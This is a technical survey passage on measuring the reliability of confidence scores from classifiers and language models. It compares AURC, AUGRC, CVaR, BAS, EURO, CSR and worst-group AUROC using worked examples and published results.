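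Carlini and colleagues then tested earlier attacks by the new standard. Among the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, the one with the lowest accuracy (53.5%) had the highest true positive rate (2.2%) at a 0.1% false positive rate. Three others with accuracies above 59% had true positive rates of 0.1% or less. The two measures don't always conflict, since Carlini and colleagues' new attack was best on both, with 63.8% accuracy and an 8.4% true positive rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two later attacks that both had an AUROC of about 0.81 but differed widely at very low false positive rates.

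One important point from the argument applies to confidence scores. The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful, and an average over all thresholds does not account for this. Other parts of the argument apply less well.

Carlini and colleagues dismiss false positive rates above 50% as irrelevant to a practical attack. For confidence scores, whether such rates are relevant depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and a user accepts half of its errors and nearly all of its right answers, about 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong, which may be acceptable.

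They also prefer true and false positive rates to precision, the share of positive guesses that are correct, because an attacker often doesn't know how many people in the population are members. But someone evaluating a confidence score on marked answers knows the model's accuracy, at least on the test set, so selective risk, which takes accuracy into account, is usually more useful.

The largest difference from privacy research is how much coverage people need. An attacker succeeds by exposing a handful of people, but a help desk whose confidence score identifies 0.1% of right answers with certainty still has to check nearly everything by hand. The very low false positive rates used as limits in privacy research also require large test sets, because with 100 wrong answers the smallest rate above zero is 1%.

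### AURC and AUGRC

A developer who doesn't know which cut-off users will choose needs one figure that covers every threshold and still reflects risk. Let $e_k$ be the number of wrong answers among the $k$ most confident of $N$ answers. Two candidates are

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{k},\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{N}$$

AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages. AUGRC averages the generalised risk, which is the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing AURC with AUGRC. The formulas differ only in the denominator, but this greatly changes the comparison of A and B.

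| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| AUGRC | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |

AUGRC is the same for A and B because it depends only on accuracy and AUROC. To see why, choose an answer at random and use its score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that a second random answer is wrong and ranks above it. If the first answer is right, which has probability *a*, the second must be wrong and outrank it, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC). If the first is wrong, the second must also be wrong, and it ranks higher half the time. Adding the two cases gives

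$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

For A and B this is 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095. (Summing over the 1,000 thresholds gives 0.00955, because the formula ignores the small steps between them.) At a fixed error rate, AUGRC and AUROC always rank scoring methods in the same order. If a paper reports accuracy and AUROC, readers can calculate AUGRC from them, unless the paper grades some errors as worse than others, which AUGRC allows but AUROC doesn't.

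The difference in AURC comes mostly from A's five confident errors. An error at rank *t* is among the accepted answers at every coverage of *t*/*N* or higher, so it adds (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)/*N* to AURC. A's most confident error adds 0.0075, which is more than the AURC of a perfect ranking. Together, the five errors account for 0.031 of A's AURC of 0.036.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight of each error in AURC for a very large test set. The weight is −ln *u*, where *u* is the fraction of answers with higher confidence than the error. An error at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6 and one in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. In AUGRC, the weights are 1 − *u*, or 0.99 and 0.5 for the same two errors, a ratio of 2 to 1. The AURC weights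 average to one, so a random score has an AURC equal to the model's overall error rate. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that the AURC weights resemble those in inverse focal loss, a training objective that emphasises examples on which a model is already confident.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive, although three of them had previously argued for AURC as the main measure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). The group still recommends selective risk for a user with a fixed threshold, because it measures the risk to a patient that an accepted diagnosis is wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds. They argue that before a threshold is chosen, an evaluation should measure how likely any incoming case is to be both accepted and wrong, including cases that the system might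 later reject. Selective risk leaves rejected cases out of its denominator, so a single error can dominate when few answers are accepted.

AURC can therefore improve when accuracy and AUROC both get worse. Ranking C, for example, has 840 right answers, then 110 wrong, then 50 right. Its accuracy is 89% and its AUROC is 0.944, both lower than A's, but its AURC is 0.012, a third of A's 0.036. Its AUGRC of 0.0116 is worse than A's, as Traub and colleagues would want.

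The same pattern appeared in real data, in a comparison of two scoring methods on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and higher AUROC, but worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets to see how often the choice of measure matters. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one score rose from eighth to third. They repeated the rankings on 500 resampled test sets per dataset and found that each measure gave a stable order, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes. The benchmark doesn't establish which measure to use.

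### When the extra weight is useful

Traub and colleagues require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays fixed. They define ranking quality as AUROC does, by the number of pairs in the wrong order. Any measure that rates B clearly above A breaks this rule, because A could gain slightly in AUROC and still rate below B. Someone who wants to distinguish A from B needs a measure that breaks the rule. A user who accepts the most confident 80% of answers would also be right to prefer C to A, because C has no errors among those answers and A has five.

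Whether AURC has the right denominator depends on what the user needs. Suppose a team wants 1,000 reliable answers to use as training data and has an unlimited supply of questions. It could accept only the most confident 1% of answers and keep going until it has enough. With A, about 500 of the 1,000 would be wrong. The team cares about the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate AURC uses. A hospital that processes 1,000 scans a day cares more about how many errors get through, so dividing by all cases, as AUGRC does, suits it better. At 1% coverage, five errors a day get through with A and none with B, while at 90% coverage, five get through with A and 45 with B.

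A heavy weight on confident errors is a poor choice if nobody will use the model at the low coverages that produce it. Coverages of 10% or less contribute 55% of A's AURC. But over coverages above 50%, A has a lower mean selective risk than B, at 1.6% against 2.0%. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. Restricting it to coverages up to 10% separates A from B, with a mean generalised risk of 0.5% for A and zero for B.

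Their CIFAR-10 example raises a different problem, which affects every measure of the high-confidence end. When a good model's confident answer is marked wrong, the marking may be mistaken. If a grader wrongly rejects the most confident answer in B, AURC rises from 0.010 to 0.018, an increase of about three quarters, while AUGRC rises by about a tenth. Automated grading of text makes such mistakes likely. High-confidence errors are few, so researchers can check them by hand before publishing a figure that depends on them.

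### Ties at the top of the ranking

All of these measures require separating the most confident 1% or 10% of answers from the rest, which is often impossible with stated confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the language model Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. In Seifi and colleagues' study, 80.7% of the stated confidences that software could read were the maximum value, whether or not the answer was right.

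Suppose a model gives its highest confidence to 550 of 1,000 answers, and 10 of the 550 are wrong. No threshold accepts fewer than 550 answers, so the selective risk at 10% coverage has no definite value. Software will usually return a number anyway:

- If it accepts a random 100 of the tied answers, the expected risk is 10/550, or 1.8%.
- If it takes the tied answers in the order they appear in the data file, the risk can be anything from 0% to 10%.
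- If it draws a straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to 1.8% at 55% coverage, the risk is 0.3%, which no threshold or random selection can be expected to achieve.

The straight line also halves the area under this part of the risk-coverage curve, from 0.010 to 0.005. This reduction is as large as the entire AURC of B's perfect counterpart in the earlier table.

Ties also affect the fixed-rate measures. If the model makes 100 errors in total, the highest available threshold accepts 10% of them, so the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is zero if the user must apply a threshold. It is 6% if the user may accept a random tenth of the tied group.

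A random part of a group of answers tied in confidence has the same expected error rate as the whole group. Straight lines across a tie are therefore correct for the ROC curve and for generalised risk, but wrong for selective risk, which divides the number of errors by the number of accepted answers. This makes AUGRC easier to calculate consistently than AURC when there are many ties.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* describes two faults in earlier AURC software. One program treated tied answers as separate decisions, which added noise. Another let the risk fall to zero beyond the highest threshold, which favoured methods with many answers tied at the highest confidence. The paper's version extends the risk of the most confident group, 1.8% in the example, back to zero coverage.

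Merdjanovska and colleagues compared confidence methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of them. Agreement between repeated samples ranked best or worst depending on whether steps or straight lines joined the curve's points. The researchers recommend steps. They also reduced ties by weighting the possible confidence digits by their token probabilities, instead of using only the digits the model wrote. This gave the best result with steps, 2.3 points above ordinary stated confidence.

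### Entropy scores and correctness probes

When many answers tie for the highest confidence and some of them are wrong, there is a minimum risk that no threshold can go below. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how spread out the answers were across the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions had zero entropy, including both correct answers and confident errors, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

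Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy and two other entropy-based scores with a correctness probe that reads the model's activations just before it starts to answer. They also combined the probe with each entropy score. The tests covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. Because AUROC can obscure the failures that matter most in deployment, they also reported two measures of selective prediction:

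- Excess AURC is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy. It is 0.030 for A and 0.005 for B.
- Target calibration error, or TCE, measures whether a user gets the risk they asked for. For each target between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues chose the threshold that accepted the most answers without exceeding the target on one set of questions. They then applied it to a new set and averaged the absolute gap between the actual error rate and the target.

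The clearest reason to look beyond AUROC comes from Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. Semantic entropy and the probe had the same AUROC (0.752) and similar excess AURC (0.170 and 0.161). But semantic entropy missed the target risk by an average of 21.5 percentage points (a TCE of 0.215), compared with 7.4 for the probe. The comparison is imprecise because semantic entropy's TCE has a standard deviation of about 15 points across resampled test sets.

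For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC (0.811) of the seven scores. Yet none of the entropy scores could bring the error rate below 15% while the model answered a useful share of questions. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC to 0.791 but improved excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114 and TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. Each of these differences is smaller than its standard deviation. The test sets had only about 150 questions each, so a few confident errors could change the result.

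Adding the probe usually improved both AUROC and the selective-prediction measures across models and datasets. The main exception was adding it to semantic entropy on the medical exam questions, which the models answered correctly only 17% to 23% of the time. On those questions, adding the probe raised Ministral's TCE from 0.196 to 0.532.

TCE has a weakness as a safety measure because it penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one equally far above it. A hospital that asks for at most 15% errors would be pleased to get 5%. TCE also needs a convention for systems that refuse every question. When a model does this at every target, Phillips and colleagues substitute its overall error rate. They advise caution in reading results at very strict targets.

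A better ranking doesn't guarantee a lower TCE either. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, combining the probe with semantic entropy gave the best AUROC (0.910) and excess AURC (0.046), but a higher TCE (0.077) than semantic entropy alone (0.045). AUROC and excess AURC depend only on how a score orders the test answers, while TCE also depends on whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions gives the same error rate on another.

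## Tail-risk measures and asymmetric scores

Selective risk and other measures of high-confidence answers count the errors a user accepts. They don't reflect how overconfident the model was in each error or how much harm the error did. Tail-risk measures assign every answer a loss, which is higher for worse outcomes, and then summarise the largest losses.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The two standard summaries of tail risk come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that at most a stated fraction of cases exceed. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 1% level expects to lose more than $10 million on at most 1% of days. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases, here the worst 1% of days.

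Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, draw on a framework by Rockafellar and Uryasev, two researchers in risk management, from which a convenient formula for CVaR follows. For N answers with losses ℓ and a worst fraction β,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta=\min\{v:\text{share of losses above }v\le\beta\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{\kappa}\left(\kappa+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\kappa,0)\right)$$

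Setting κ to the VaR gives the minimum. If βN is a whole number, CVaR is the mean of the βN largest losses. At β = 1 it is the mean of all the losses, and as β shrinks it approaches the largest loss.

VaR can miss a failure concentrated in a few answers. If 5 answers in 1,000 have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0.01, the VaR at the 1% level is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the five large losses were a thousand times larger. CVaR at the same level is 0.505 and increases as those five losses grow.

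### Why the loss must be graded

The simplest loss for a model's answers is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, CVaR adds nothing to the error rate. The worst fraction β of answers contains as many errors as will fit. If the error rate *e* is at least β, they are all errors and the average is 1. Otherwise, all the errors fit, and they make up a share *e*/β of the group:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min\left(1,\frac{e}{\beta}\right)$$

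Rankings A and B both have 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The calculation doesn't use confidence, so the worst 5% averages 1 and the worst 20% averages 0.5 for both.

A useful tail measure needs a graded loss. One option is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Another is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A third is the severity of the harm an error causes.

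To compare these on A and B, we need actual confidence values. Suppose that in A the five errors at the top have a confidence of 0.99, the 900 right answers have 0.90 and the other 95 errors have 0.10. In B, the first 855 right answers have 0.90, the 100 errors have 0.30 and the last 45 right answers have 0.20.

| Loss | Answers averaged | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | All | 0.015 | 0.046 |
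| Squared error | Worst 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Squared error | Worst 1% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Squared error, right answers counted as zero | Worst 1% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Log loss | Worst 1% | 2.36 | 1.61 |

A has the larger loss in three of the four tail rows, and B has the larger loss in the other. Under squared error, A looks worse when the tail contains up to seven answers and B looks worse when it contains eight or more, so raising the tail level from 0.7% to 0.8% reverses the comparison. At 1%, B looks worse under squared error but A looks worse under log loss, which gives more weight to A's five extreme errors.

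B's large squared errors all come from correct answers given with too little confidence. A hospital that reviews every answer with confidence below 0.5 would check those 45 answers unnecessarily, which takes time but harms nobody. Leaving them out of the loss cuts B's figure from 0.64 to 0.09. A published CVaR means little without its level and loss, and both need to be justified by how people will use the score.

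### Comparing models at every level

Stochastic dominance avoids the need to choose a level by comparing two models at every level. Model X first-order dominates model Y if, at every loss threshold, the share of X's answers with a greater loss is no larger than Y's, and at one or more thresholds it is smaller. X second-order dominates Y if X's CVaR is no higher than Y's at every β and lower at one or more.

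Neither A nor B dominates the other in either sense under squared error. Lowering the confidence of A's five worst errors from 0.99 to 0.60 would reduce the loss on each to 0.36, and A would then dominate B in both senses.

First-order dominance also has the advantage of always giving the same result for squared error and log loss, because both rise with the gap between confidence and outcome. But evaluators still have to decide whether underconfident right answers count. If they don't, neither A nor B dominates, because A's CVaR is higher up to the worst 6% of answers and B's is higher beyond that.

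The disadvantage is that dominance often can't rank two models. A model with a lower loss on 999 of 1,000 answers doesn't dominate a rival if its highest loss is slightly above the rival's highest loss.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

If a measure counts only wrong answers, assigning zero confidence to every answer produces no loss. A better measure would penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence while still making it best to report confidence truthfully. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) derive such a measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, from the choice between accepting an answer and withholding it.

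Each user has a risk threshold *t* between 0 and 1. Accepting a right answer scores 1, withholding any answer scores 0, and accepting a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −1 at *t* = 0.5 and −9 at *t* = 0.9. With these scores, accepting is worthwhile exactly when the probability of being right is at least *t*. The user doesn't know that probability, so they accept when the stated confidence *s* is at least *t*.

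Wu and colleagues then average over all values of *t* with equal weight. Since a user accepts only if *t* is no greater than *s*, the average for one answer is an integral from 0 to *s*:

$$U(s)=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

BAS is the mean of U over all answers. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected value of U is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), is zero at *s* = *p*, so the expected score is highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being right.

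| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

The threshold *t* has the same role as the cost ratio *c* in Hand's argument against AUROC, and BAS meets his demand that the weights on it be the same for every scoring method. The choice of weights still matters. Wu and colleagues also offer versions that give more weight to cautious users, with weights of 2*t* or 3*t*². For the confidence values above, these change which ranking scores higher:

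| Weight on *t* | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| 2*t* | 0.698 | 0.692 |
| 3*t*² | 0.614 | 0.623 |

BAS averages over all answers, so five errors at 0.99 lower A's score by only 0.018 in the equal-weight version. B loses more from its 45 underconfident right answers. A user who worries mainly about rare confident errors would need the steepest weighting or a CVaR.

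### What BAS found in language models

Wu and colleagues asked twelve language models short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics questions (AIME), and had them state a confidence with each answer. Withholding every answer gives a BAS of zero, so a negative score means that a user who followed the stated confidence would, on average over thresholds, do worse than one who never used the model. All twelve models had negative scores on SimpleQA, from −0.48 to −3.86, and positive scores on MedQA.

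Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy, ECE and AURC on SimpleQA, but very different BAS:

| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| ECE | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| AURC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BAS | −2.97 | −1.26 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama making more errors with confidence close to 1. Raising an error's confidence from 0.95 to 1.00 adds at most 0.05 to its calibration gap but lowers its BAS by 6.2.

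They describe these errors as rare, which can't be right for this comparison. They cap confidence at 0.9999 to keep the logarithm finite, so each answer scores between −8.2 and 1. For the means to differ by 1.71, the two models' scores must differ on at least 18% of the questions. The cap also affects the gap. With a cap of 0.999999, an error stated with full certainty would score −12.8 instead of −8.2, and models that often claim complete certainty would fall further behind.

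In these tests, BAS correlated closely with the much older log loss. Both depend mostly on ln(1 − *s*) for confident errors, and the models were rarely underconfident. But the two can differ. Suppose a model gets one answer right and another wrong. Confidence of 0.999 in both gives the same log loss (3.45) as confidence of 0.001 in both, but the BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about zero in the second. BAS is useful when a developer has to choose between an overconfident model and an underconfident one.

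Much of the overconfidence was easy to remove. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities and kept the most probable, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, while its AURC hardly changed. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on a separate set of questions, raised it to 0.02. For another model, 50 to 100 graded answers were enough for most of the gain. A low BAS is a reason not to take a model's stated confidence at face value, but it is much less informative about how well the model would do after recalibration.

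### EURO

BAS has no lower limit, which makes a figure such as −2.97 hard to interpret. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a utility score between 0 and 1 called EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle). The user chooses *u*, the value of withholding a wrong answer, on a scale where the value of accepting a right one is 1 − *u*. The best policy with well-calibrated confidence is to accept answers whose confidence is above *u*. Then

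$$\mathrm{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,n_{\text{right, accepted}}+u\,n_{\text{wrong, withheld}}}{(1-u)\,n_{\text{right}}+u\,n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The denominator is the utility of an oracle that accepts every right answer and withholds every wrong one, so the oracle scores 1. A model that does the reverse on every answer scores 0.

Subramani and colleagues designed EURO to fix two faults in ECE: it can rank confidence scores in the wrong order, and it ignores the stakes. For a model that is right half the time, a constant confidence of 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero, while a score that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0.25. EURO ranks the two correctly, averaging 0.75 for the constant score and 0.94 for the second over all values of *u*. EURO also changes with the stakes. The second score gets 1.0 at *u* = 0.5 but 0.9 at *u* = 0.9, where a user would withhold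 every answer.

Under both EURO and BAS, accepting a wrong answer is *u*/(1 − *u*) times as bad as withholding a right one. BAS fixes the value of a right answer at 1 for every user, so the penalty for an error grows without limit as users become more cautious. EURO limits the effect of any single error by making the value of a right answer and the penalty for an error sum to 1. For a model that is right half the time, the average EURO equals one minus the mean squared error.

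EURO is therefore poor at detecting a few extreme errors. At *u* = 0.95, a user of ranking A accepts only the five confident errors, while a user of ranking B accepts nothing. Yet EURO differs little between them, at 0.64 for A and 0.68 for B, because both users get credit for withholding the remaining errors.

Subramani and colleagues tested several confidence estimators on six language models. On a task that required the models to call software functions, two simple estimators had a calibration error of 0.02 (on a smoothed version of ECE) and an average EURO of 0.78. A probe of the models' late-layer activations had a worse calibration error, 0.07, but a better EURO, 0.87. On summaries of scientific papers, every estimator, including the models' raw token probabilities, scored 0.92 for the most cautious users, probably because these users would withhold nearly all the summaries whichever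 estimator they used.

### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object to ECE because it treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy as equally serious at every confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, that gap raises the error rate from the expected 45% to 50%. At 0.95, it doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. Their Calibrated Size Ratio, or CSR, divides each error by the chance of error that its confidence implied:

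$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i\in W}\frac{1}{1-s_i}$$

A perfectly calibrated score has a CSR of about 1, and overconfidence raises it. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated score would need ten times as many answers to produce these errors by chance. In a set of 1,000 answers, one error at 0.99999 confidence adds 100 to the CSR but can change ECE by at most 0.001. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset with at least one error, some set of confidence values keeps ECE below 1/N while making CSR arbitrarily large.

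CSR can also miss confident errors, because underconfidence elsewhere offsets them. It is 0.61 for ranking A and 0.14 for B, so it flags neither, even though A's five most confident answers are all wrong. If A were calibrated, about 90 of its 900 answers at 0.90 would be wrong, adding 0.9 to the ratio, but none are. If the five top errors were at 0.995 instead of 0.99, A's CSR would be 1.11. Calculating CSR separately for answers above a high confidence threshold would avoid this offsetting. The five answers at 0.99 alone have a CSR of 100.

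Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert a CSR above 1 into a "risk probability", using a normal approximation to how much CSR varies for a calibrated score. A value of 0.95 means that a calibrated score would have a lower CSR about 95% of the time, not that the score being evaluated has a 95% chance of being overconfident. They also recommend reporting a second measure alongside CSR, because a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has a CSR of exactly 1 but no practical value. They use confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total stated confidence given to correct answers.

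CSR is undefined when a wrong answer has a confidence of exactly 1. Models often state the maximum confidence, so anyone applying CSR to stated confidence must choose a cap below 1, as with BAS.

### A radiology exam that deducts points

Exam scoring can penalize confident errors directly. The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared the accuracy of AI models and doctors on 50 difficult cases. It reports 30% for the best model, GPT-5, and 45% for radiology trainees. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and collects a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. It also lets the model say that it doesn't know.

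The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which a right diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Human radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but it didn't have the highest combined score. The laboratory at Ashoka University in India that developed the test found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

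If each case is worth up to 10 points, someone who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists' score and 69% to match Claude Fable 5's.

The rule, as The Decoder describes it, penalises confident errors, but it is symmetric, with equal gains and losses at every confidence level. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore gains most on average by claiming full confidence, and one with a 40% chance does best to say it doesn't know, while the levels in between are never the best choice. Under BAS, by contrast, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.23 if it states 0.60 and −0.85 if it states 0.99. A wrong diagnosis can also do far more harm than a referral to a radiologist, so a deduction equal to the reward is probably too small.

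A model can also look reliable because it is rarely confident. *RadRef* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports, tested four image models as checkers of individual findings. RadVLM-7B was the best at separating present from absent findings (AUROC 0.878), and it never confidently denied a finding that was present. But it was confident about only 6.5% of findings, and its rankings of reports agreed with radiologists 60% of the time. MedGemma-27B was confident about 55% of findings and made more confident errors, but its rankings agreed with radiologists 73% of the time. The intervals for the two agreement figures overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

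### How bad is each error?

BAS, EURO and CSR, like AUROC, do not account for how much harm an error does. Accounting for harm requires a severity for each error.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight language models to 10,000 questions in eight subjects. The scale runs in half points from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. Other language models acted as judges. Wang then borrowed a formula from seismology, where the number of earthquakes falls steadily as magnitude rises:

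$$\log_{10}N(M\ge m)=a-b\,m$$

Here N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with severity of at least *m*, *a* sets the overall number of errors, and *b* is the slope. A smaller *b* means severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, respectively. In the fitted tail, each extra point of severity reduces the number of errors by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

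With the judges' scores, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other and slopes with non-overlapping 95% intervals. Wang's headline figure of 85 pairs, based on "human-consensus scoring", is doubtful because the human raters marked only 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs.

Even the count of 31 depends on the method. Each answer usually had two judges, and the count ranged from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combined their scores. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the new ranking of models by slope had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the original. A simpler measure, the number of errors scoring at least 3 as a share of those scoring at least 1, had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the slope. Wang discloses these problems. The results suggest that models with equal error rates can differ in how severe their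 errors are, but are too fragile to show which models are worse.

CVaR could replace the fitted slope, but on a scale with a maximum it has the same problem as it does with right-or-wrong losses. If at least 1% of a model's answers score the maximum of 4, the worst 1% averages 4 regardless of the other answers.

Severity alone also doesn't measure confidence. To evaluate a confidence score, we can set the loss to the severity of each accepted error and to zero for each withheld answer. Suppose a user of ranking A accepts every answer at 0.90 or above. If the five confident errors are misspelled names with a severity of 0.5, the worst 0.5% of losses average 0.5. If one of those errors is instead a wrong drug dose with a severity of 4, the average rises to 1.2, while AUROC and selective risk stay the same.

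### Training on the tail

Developers can also train a model to minimise CVaR instead of the average loss. Verma and colleagues warn that this improves calibration for the answers with the largest losses at the expense of the rest. They write CVaR as the average loss plus a term for the tail, minus a term for everything outside it, and infer the trade-off from the minus sign.

The term after the minus sign exactly cancels the losses outside the tail, which the average loss already includes, and leaves the average over the tail. A model's losses on ordinary answers therefore don't affect its CVaR as long as they stay below those in the tail, so minimising CVaR doesn't reward the model for doing either better or worse on those answers.

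That indifference can still be a problem. In ranking B, the worst 1% under squared error are right answers with a confidence of 0.20. If the confidence of the 855 right answers at the top fell from 0.90 to 0.30, the CVaR at 1% would still be 0.64, but those answers would tie with all 100 errors, making the confidence score almost useless. For this reason, Verma and colleagues consider CVaR a poor default for training general-purpose language models, though they think it could suit fine-tuning for specific safety-critical uses.

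They argue that the trade-off is acceptable because no model is perfectly calibrated, so developers should put the miscalibration where wrong decisions do the least harm. A hospital might tolerate vague probabilities for healthy patients if the model became more reliable for patients with a rare and dangerous disease.

They illustrate this with simulated data in which 20% of patients have such a disease. They trained one model on the average loss and another on CVaR over the worst 70% of losses, a mild form of tail training. With CVaR, ECE among the sick patients fell from 21.1% to 7.5%. The feared drop in overall performance didn't appear. ECE over the whole population also fell, from 6.4% to 3.7%, and AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

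These results come from one artificial dataset and a very simple model. The lower ECE for sick patients may mean only that the second model assigned them higher probabilities. Everyone in that group has the disease, so a well-calibrated model that gives some of them a 70% chance of having it would appear miscalibrated within the group.

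## Worst-case performance across groups, datasets and attacks

"Worst case" has three meanings in the evaluation of confidence scores, and each needs its own measurement:

- The worst named group is the poorest result on a list of groups that the evaluator chose in advance, such as medical specialties, languages or test datasets.
- The worst discovered region is the poorest part of the data that a search can find without such a list.
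- The worst attack is the poorest result that someone can force by altering the model's inputs.

Ranking A, which has an AUROC of 0.95 despite five wrong answers at the top, could hide any of these. Suppose all five errors concern children's drug doses. The failure appears in the results if the evaluator listed that subject as a group. Otherwise, the evaluator can find it only by searching. An attacker who works out why the model is so confident about those five questions can write many more like them.

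### Worst-group AUROC and the power mean

Worst-group AUROC is the lowest AUROC of any group, with each group's AUROC computed using only examples from that group. The groups can also be whole datasets. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch tested had a worst-dataset AUROC of 0.62.

AUROC is undefined for a group unless the model gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong. The worst-group AUROC therefore leaves out any group where the model gets every answer wrong, even though that could be the most dangerous group. To show these failures, evaluators should report each group's accuracy beside its AUROC.

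The minimum also ignores every group except one, so it can't distinguish a model with one weak group from a model with ten. The power mean uses all the groups but gives the weak ones more weight. If *A* with subscript *g* is the AUROC within group *g*, and there are G groups, then

$$M_p=\left(\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}A_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Borkan and colleagues used a power mean with an exponent of −5 to combine scores across identity groups, such as religions, in a 2019 competition to build software that flags toxic comments. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and the result approaches the lowest score as the exponent becomes more negative. Entrants therefore gained most by improving on the groups where their software was weakest.

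| Summary | Nine groups at 0.90, one at 0.50 | Weak group raised to 0.60 | One strong group raised to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Power mean, exponent −5 | 0.733 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

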